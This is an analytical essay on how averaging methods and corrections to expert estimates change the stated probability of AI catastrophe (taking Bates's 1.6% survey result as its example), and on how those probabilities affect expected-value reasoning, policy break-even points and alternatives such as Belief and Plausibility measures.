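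The choice of average made a large difference in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay in which Alex Bates put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), if anyone builds one, at about 1.6%. The essay won a third prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for work that might change its views on AI. Schukraft (2023) notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

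Bates used a chain of six steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and asked readers of forums interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the ones before it. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, and then pooled the answers to each question geometrically:

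| Step, if AGI exists and the earlier steps happen | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It gets the opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

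Multiplying the six figures gives 18.7%. Bates thought this was misleading because it hides how much people disagree about each step. He therefore used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate whether humanity is alone in the universe. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the six answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. The arithmetic mean of the products was 9.7%, and the geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%.

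Bates explains the low figure by noting that high and low answers do not cancel in a product. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% would not raise it. This is true, but it does not by itself lower the overall probability. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and for each step half of the respondents say 99% and half say 1%. If we draw an answer for each step at random and multiply them, a quarter of the products are 98%, half are 0.99%, and a quarter are 0.01%. Their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as averaging each step to 50% and multiplying. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 2.6%. Three quarters of the products are below 1%, consistent with Bates's explanation, but the tenfold drop from 25% to 2.6% comes entirely from the choice of average.

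### Opinions and possible worlds

Bates describes the products as possible worlds and says that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%, since about half of the products are below that figure. Around 5% of them are 50% or higher. If these shares are the chances of living in each kind of world, the most dangerous 5% of worlds contribute at least 2.5 percentage points of risk, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

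As another example, suppose a fair coin decides which of two biased coins to flip, one that lands heads 49% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. Over a thousand repetitions, about 250 of the second flips will be heads. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%, which would predict only 90 heads. Whenever the probabilities describe situations we might be in, and we know how likely each situation is, the overall probability is their arithmetic mean, weighted by those likelihoods. For that reason, Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the contest results, called the geometric mean of odds irrelevant and said that the headline figure should have been 9.7%.

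In the same discussion, which Schukraft's announcement started, Sevilla defended the geometric mean because Bates had surveyed opinions, and geometric pooling has the better record with opinions about complex events. If a few dissenters might distort the result, an analyst can replace the most extreme answers with the 5th and 95th percentiles. Sevilla thought it safe to ignore anyone who gives exactly 0%. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and considered the spread of the products more important than any average of them.

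Sevilla thought the main fault was instead that taking each step from a different respondent treats the answers as independent, although someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others. Another reader gave the example of two people, one who assigns 10% to each of six steps and one who assigns 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the arithmetic mean of the products falls to 2.6%. The essay itself describes the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

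Sevilla would have kept each person's answers together and pooled the totals. Bates later calculated those figures, so we can compare the two faults:

| How the steps are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a random respondent | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six steps | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the estimate by a factor of 1.8 in the first column and 1.4 in the second. Changing the type of average changes it by much more, a factor of six in the first row and more than seven in the second. So assuming independence was a mistake, but it explains much less of the 1.6% than the choice of average does.

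Even Sevilla's preferred method doesn't give a stable answer here. Bates also asked respondents directly for their overall probability of catastrophe, and the geometric pool of those answers was 23.2%. Pooling the totals implied by each respondent's six steps in the same way gives 2.3%. Respondents evidently did not reach their overall estimates by multiplying their steps, and it isn't obvious which figure better represents what they believe.

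The 1.6% also depended on a few very low answers. When Bates reran the model without the lowest tenth of the answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

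## What the choice does to expected value

If a government set its budget for preventing an AI catastrophe in proportion to the risk, Bates's 9.7% would justify six times as much spending as the 1.6%. Expected value is proportional in the same way. It is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and once someone has settled on a probability, it makes no difference which scale they used to reach it. Sienicki and Sienicki give the standard formula for a loss that occurs only if a particular event happens:

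expected loss = probability of the event × average loss if it happens

Moderating an estimate changes only the probability. The optimist's move from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the expected loss by 100, and the pessimist's move from 99% to 90% cuts it by 9%. The pessimist's move matters far more for anything that has value only if humanity survives, such as a pension or a fifty-year research project. Its expected value rises tenfold for the pessimist, whose estimated chance of survival goes from 1% to 10%, and falls by only 1% for the optimist.

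### Halving the odds and halving the probability

The value of an action against a risk also depends on how much of the risk it removes. Suppose one safety measure halves the odds of catastrophe and another halves the probability.

| Chance of catastrophe | Points removed by halving the odds | Points removed by halving the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
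| 90% | 8.2 | 45 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 49.5 |

For small risks, probability and odds are practically the same. At 99%, halving the probability lowers it by almost 50 percentage points, while halving the odds, from 99:1 to 49.5:1, lowers the probability by less than one.

If the measure halves the odds of catastrophe, the optimist's correction raises the measure's value about 100-fold and the pessimist's raises it about 8-fold. A pessimist who takes the advice to be humbler therefore has more reason to act. If the measure instead halves the probability, the optimist's correction still raises its value 100-fold, but the pessimist's lowers it by 9%.

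The general rule comes from differentiating the log-odds, x, with respect to the probability, p:

x = ln p − ln(1 − p)

dx/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / (p(1 − p))

A small change in log-odds therefore changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.0001 when p is 0.01%, 0.0099 at both 1% and 99%, and 0.09 at 90%, and it peaks at 0.25 at even odds. Halving the odds is a fairly large change, so the approximation is less accurate. The exact reduction in probability is p(1 − p)/(2 − p), which peaks at 17 percentage points for a risk of about 59%. If a measure removes a fixed share of the risk instead, the reduction is proportional to p and keeps growing up to 100%.

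Which kind of measure is realistic depends on what a catastrophe requires. Howes's *Defence from extinction and log-odds* discusses a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg in which a disaster has to start, grow, and then kill everyone. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, so halving any one of them halves the total. Likewise, halving one of the optimist's four 10% probabilities reduces the total from 0.01% to 0.005%.

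For a pessimist who expects many separate routes to catastrophe, by contrast, reducing the risk from one route adds little to the chance of survival. Seven independent routes at 50% each leave a 0.8% chance of survival. Halving the risk from one route raises that to 1.2%, a gain of only 0.4 points, because the other six still carry a 50% risk each. If the pessimist comes to believe in only three of the routes, their estimate of the total risk falls to 87.5%, and halving the risk from one of them gains 6.25 points, 16 times as much.

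### A policy that costs 0.1% of what is at stake

Suppose a policy halves the probability of catastrophe but sacrifices 0.1% of everything a catastrophe would destroy. It is worth adopting if the probability is above 0.2%, because halving it then saves more than 0.1% in expectation. An optimist who puts the probability at 0.01% should reject the policy, since it would lose 20 times as much as it saves. The next table shows the results of the three corrections, each set to move 99% to 90%.

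| Correction to 0.01% | Corrected risk | Points removed by the policy | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Shift, factor 11 | 0.11% | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| Slope 0.478 | 1.2% | 0.60 | 6 |
| Linear, weight 0.184 | 9.2% | 4.6 | 46 |

The optimist still rejects the policy after a shift correction but accepts it by a wide margin after a slope or linear correction. The pessimist accepts it at both 99% and 90%, with expected benefits of 495 and 450 times the cost, so moderation doesn't change the pessimist's decision.

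An optimist who can't decide between the formulas should average the corrected probabilities, because expected value is linear in them. With equal weights, the average is 3.5%. Even someone who puts 98% weight on the shift and 2% on the linear correction would get 0.29% and accept the policy. Uncertainty about the scale therefore favours action, because the largest figure contributes most of the average.

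If the policy halves the odds instead, the optimist's results barely change, but a second break-even point appears near 99.9%. At 99.99%, the higher of the two figures reported for Yampolskiy, the policy would lower the probability by only 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of its cost. Someone that sure of doom, like someone sure of safety, should reject the policy because it would hardly change the chance of catastrophe. This assumes that people bear the cost now. If they bore it only in futures where they survive, a pessimist would have little to lose by agreeing to the policy.

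### Break-even points in published models

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates a break-even point from the value people place on their own lives. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of average output. In the main version of the model, the danger comes after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. This version places no value on future generations.

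The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year if the risk is 1%, 23.2% if it is 2% and 8.3% if it is 0.5%. At 0.1%, it is zero. Solving Jones's equation for other values puts the break-even point at about 0.24%, and gives these results for the optimist's three corrected figures:

| Corrected risk | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.11% (shift) | 0% |
| 1.2% (slope) | 18% |
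| 9.2% (linear) | 39% |

The choice of formula determines whether a person who began at 0.01% should favour spending nothing or more than a third of the economy. The pessimist's move from 99% to 90% would change the recommended spending by less than one percentage point, because spending in this model removes a share of the risk. Both of the pessimist's probabilities are far above the risks that Jones considers.

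These results depend heavily on how well spending reduces the risk, which nobody knows. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random, with risks between 0% and 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

In separate slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. The limit is 33% for people with logarithmic utility, who value an extra dollar in inverse proportion to what they already have. It is 2% or less for people for whom the value of extra consumption falls faster. Under the 2% limit, an optimist would let development go ahead after using the slope correction but would stop it after using the linear correction. If AI also halved death rates, the limit would be 25% even for the more cautious group, and all three corrected figures would be below it.

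The pessimist's move can cross a break-even point too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would extend this to 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The expected remaining life after a launch is 14 years if that chance is 99% and 140 years if it is 90%, so a pessimist who moves from 99% to 90% should go from refusing a launch to agreeing to it.

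The choice of formula can also reverse the decision about whether to launch. With the settings that raise the optimist's probability from 0.01% to 1%, the linear correction lowers the pessimist's only to 98.0%, and the resulting expectation of 28 years is too low to justify launching. The slope correction lowers it to 90.8%, and the resulting expectation of about 129 years is high enough.

Bostrom's threshold is easy to misuse because it compares launching immediately with never launching and counts only people who are already alive. Later models in the same paper allow a delay for safety work, which is often the better option when the risk is high. The threshold also depends on the assumption that success would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, and a pessimist at 90% would still refuse to launch.

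### Log-odds of survival as a goal

Someone nearly certain of doom will find little encouragement in expected value. If the probability of doom is 99.99%, doubling the odds of survival raises the chance of survival by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by humanity's log-odds of survival instead, under the slogan "dying with dignity". On this scale, every doubling of the odds counts as one bit, however small the chance of survival.

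*MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as a change of goal. People who think nothing they do can make survival likely could try to change their psychology, which is hard, or their beliefs, which is a popular trick. Yudkowsky instead proposes changing the goal from survival itself to raising the log-odds of survival, though the summary warns that changing one's goals is risky. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but finds the talk of dignity depressing, which is a practical failing in a proposal meant to keep people working.

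Log-odds have advantages as a unit of progress. The pessimist and the optimist could agree that a new safety technique halves the odds of catastrophe, even though it lowers the probability by 0.98 percentage points for the pessimist and 0.005 for the optimist. Log-odds also suit cases where survival depends on total effort passing an unknown threshold. If uncertainty about the threshold follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival wherever the distribution is centred.

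The immediate gain from one bit of progress also does not include its effect on the gains from later bits. Seven bits, or doublings of the odds, would raise the pessimist's chance of survival from 1% to 56%. The first adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, but the seventh adds that much only because the first six came before it. A pessimist who expects others to contribute should therefore value an early bit at more than one point.

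Treating higher log-odds as the goal can favour much worse choices. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 10% chance of survival. Another depends on a coin flip that leaves the chance at either 1% or 50%, for an overall chance of 25.5%. The second plan's average log-odds correspond to a probability of only 9.1%, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the first plan, even though it offers less than half the overall chance of survival.

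The same goal can make avoiding information seem wise. Suppose the chance of survival is 10%, and a study will show that it is either 1% or 50%. For the two possible results to average to 10%, the study must have about an 18% chance of showing 50%. Reading the result would then lower the log-odds of survival by 2.2 bits on average, although it wouldn't make anyone less safe.

A defender of the proposal can reply that log-odds are a guide to everyday effort, and that the real aim is still the probability of survival. I think this is the only sensible way to use log-odds. Any decision about which of several plans with different risks to choose, or whether to learn something, has to be based on that probability.

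Howes looks for a scale on which people should pay the same for each unit of improvement, and doubts that log-odds is that scale. The doubt is correct when there is a fixed prize for surviving a single danger. Because of the factor p(1 − p), one bit then changes the probability by 17 percentage points near 50% but by only 0.005 points at 0.01%. In that case, the scale Howes wants is the probability itself.

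Howes also considers a danger that returns every year, which reverses the result. If the annual chance of extinction is p, humanity can expect to last 1/p years, and permanently halving the chance adds another 1/p years. The halving therefore adds 2 years if the chance is 50%, 100 years if it is 1%, and 10,000 years if it is the optimist's 0.01%. Correcting 0.01% to 1% would make the halving worth a hundredth as much, whereas for a one-time danger it would make it worth a hundred times as much. Howes is unsure about this model, and most estimates of AI catastrophe concern one transition or one century. Still, anyone who values safety work for the sake of a very long future needs to say whether the danger passes.

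### A floor under every imagined catastrophe

The linear correction's floor of 9.2% would apply to every catastrophe anyone can describe. If people imagined ten unrelated catastrophes, the chance of at least one would be 62%. If they imagined twenty ways for humanity to end, of which only one could happen, the probabilities would add up to at least 184%.

Even a 1% floor is five times the break-even probability for the policy that costs 0.1%, so it would justify such a policy against each imagined catastrophe. A thousand of these policies would cost everything at stake. The floor would also apply to the possibility that the policy itself causes a catastrophe, for example by starting a war over a ban on AI. A critic who put that chance at one in a million would have to raise it to 9.2%, twice the 4.6 points that the policy is supposed to save.

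This is a version of *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky's name for the way many hypotheses with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes can overwhelm rational decisions. According to *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), before acting on such a hypothesis we need to bound its probability and stakes, and search for rival hypotheses whose probability multiplied by stakes is at least as large. A common probability floor makes that search useless, because if every hypothesis has the same probability, only the imagined stakes can rank them, and the hypothesis with the most extravagant stakes ranks first.

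The same paper warns against dismissing small probabilities altogether. Its author finds that a credence a thousand times smaller than their own could still justify research into the risk it discusses, unless the worry about Pascal's mugging requires a drastic discount.

The best reply to the objection is that the linear formula does not require a fallback of 50%. If the optimist's argument has a 2% chance of failing, the policy easily passes with a fallback of 50% and barely passes with one of 10%. It fails with a fallback of 5%, which gives a corrected risk of 0.11%. Someone who uses the linear formula therefore has to defend a separate fallback for each catastrophe. This is possible for AI, where people can argue about specific mechanisms. The requirement also rules out most of the invented cases, because their fallbacks are tiny.

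### The cost of false alarms

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that more uncertainty makes the case for precaution clearer and is no reason to wait, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane while that is still possible. For dangers that multiply and threaten a whole system, as pandemics do, they demand evidence of no harm before anyone relaxes. They limit the rule to such dangers because they concede that there are "frivolous risk claims", just as there are frivolous lawsuits.

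In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers focus their objection on that concession. Separating frivolous claims from serious ones requires judging how probable they are, even if nobody writes down a number. Without such judgements, any vocal group with a worst-case story could veto a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

A curve for forecasters about as skilled as superforecasters shows how catching more real threats also means raising more false alarms. To catch 50% of real threats, these forecasters would also raise the alarm over 16% of harmless ones. To catch 84%, they would raise it over 50% of harmless ones, and to catch 99%, over 90%. If one candidate threat in a hundred is real, catching 99% of real threats produces about 90 false alarms for each one caught, compared with 32 when catching 50%. The curve describes events with probabilities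 between 10% and 90%, so forecasters would probably do worse on rarer ones.

Even 90 false alarms may be acceptable. A policy that breaks even at a probability of 0.2% is worth adopting with up to 499 false alarms for each real threat, as long as society can afford to respond to them all. Tetlock and colleagues doubt it can, because serious preparation soon becomes expensive and forces people to set priorities.

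In their reply, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, say that the language of false positives suits medicine but not insurance. People who insure a house that never burns down have not responded to a false alarm. They also argue that a good estimate of the probability of passing some threshold may say little about the expected loss. If K is the threshold and P(x) is the chance of a loss larger than x, the part of the expected loss that comes from outcomes beyond K is

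K × P(K) + the integral of P(x) from K upwards

The first term treats every disaster as if it only just reached the threshold, and the second adds the losses beyond the threshold. In a *Pareto distribution*, a common model of extreme losses, the second term equals the first divided by α − 1, where α measures how quickly large losses become rare. The two terms are equal when α is 2, but the second is ten times the first when α is 1.1. Taleb and colleagues put α below 1 for wars and pandemics, which makes the theoretical expected loss infinite.

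This is a strong objection to using a single probability for a vaguely defined catastrophe that might kill a million people or several billion. It is weaker for extinction, where the loss is fixed if we count only people now alive. A pessimist and an optimist who both mean extinction can each multiply their probability by that loss, though the probabilities are still just as hard to check.

Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. Tetlock and colleagues offer a more favourable case, in which a president's advisers raise the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10% in late 2019. For a policy that halves the risk, the first change raises the most worth spending from 7.5% to 8.5% of what is at stake, and the second raises it from 0.5% to 5%. Better probabilities are useful when they cross the break-even point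 of a policy someone is considering, and a tenfold change is much more likely to do that.

### Belief and Plausibility

Another response is to stop asking for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

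Lohn describes a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. A probability estimated from the visible sides would be 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which can't be read from a single probability.

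For AI, Lohn would record each person's certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which add up to 1. A probability of 25% could come from values of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In the first case, the person claims to know the relevant facts. In the second, they have almost no evidence either way, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%. Two people with probabilities of 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it.

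The linear correction can give the midpoint of the range that Lohn's method produces. In Lohn's method, an analyst who thinks an expert is only partly reliable multiplies the expert's probabilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe by the reliability, and assigns the rest to ignorance. With a reliability of 0.816, the optimist's Belief in catastrophe is 0.008% and the Plausibility is 18.4%. The midpoint is 9.2%, the same as the result of a linear correction with a weight of 0.184. For the pessimist, the range is 80.8% to 99.2%, with a midpoint of 90%. The linear correction therefore assigns half of the ignorance to each outcome and discards the range.

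Keeping the range is more honest, but it does not settle whether to adopt the policy. The optimist's range runs from a Belief of 0.008% to a Plausibility of 18.4%, and the policy breaks even at 0.2%, so a government would reject it if it acted on Belief and accept it if it acted on Plausibility. Lohn acknowledges that widespread ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that lead to more aggressive policy. Always acting on Plausibility would bring back the problem of the floor, because people are ignorant about most imagined catastrophes.

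Combining experts' judgments can also give very different results. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the remainder is certainty that catastrophe will not happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming and adds that analysts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. The brief recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

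People who prefer a single number can reply that every decision implies one anyway. A government that cares only about expected value and rejects the 0.1% policy is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if no one has estimated it. But the government doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 9%, because the policy is worthwhile either way.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest looking for measures that remain effective across the plausible conditions. A measure that halves the risk is worthwhile even at the optimist's original 0.01% if it costs less than 0.005% of what is at stake, so people can adopt it without agreeing on how to correct that estimate. If it costs more than 4.6%, it isn't worthwhile even after the linear correction. Between those two costs, which differ almost a thousandfold, the optimist's decision can depend on the correction formula.
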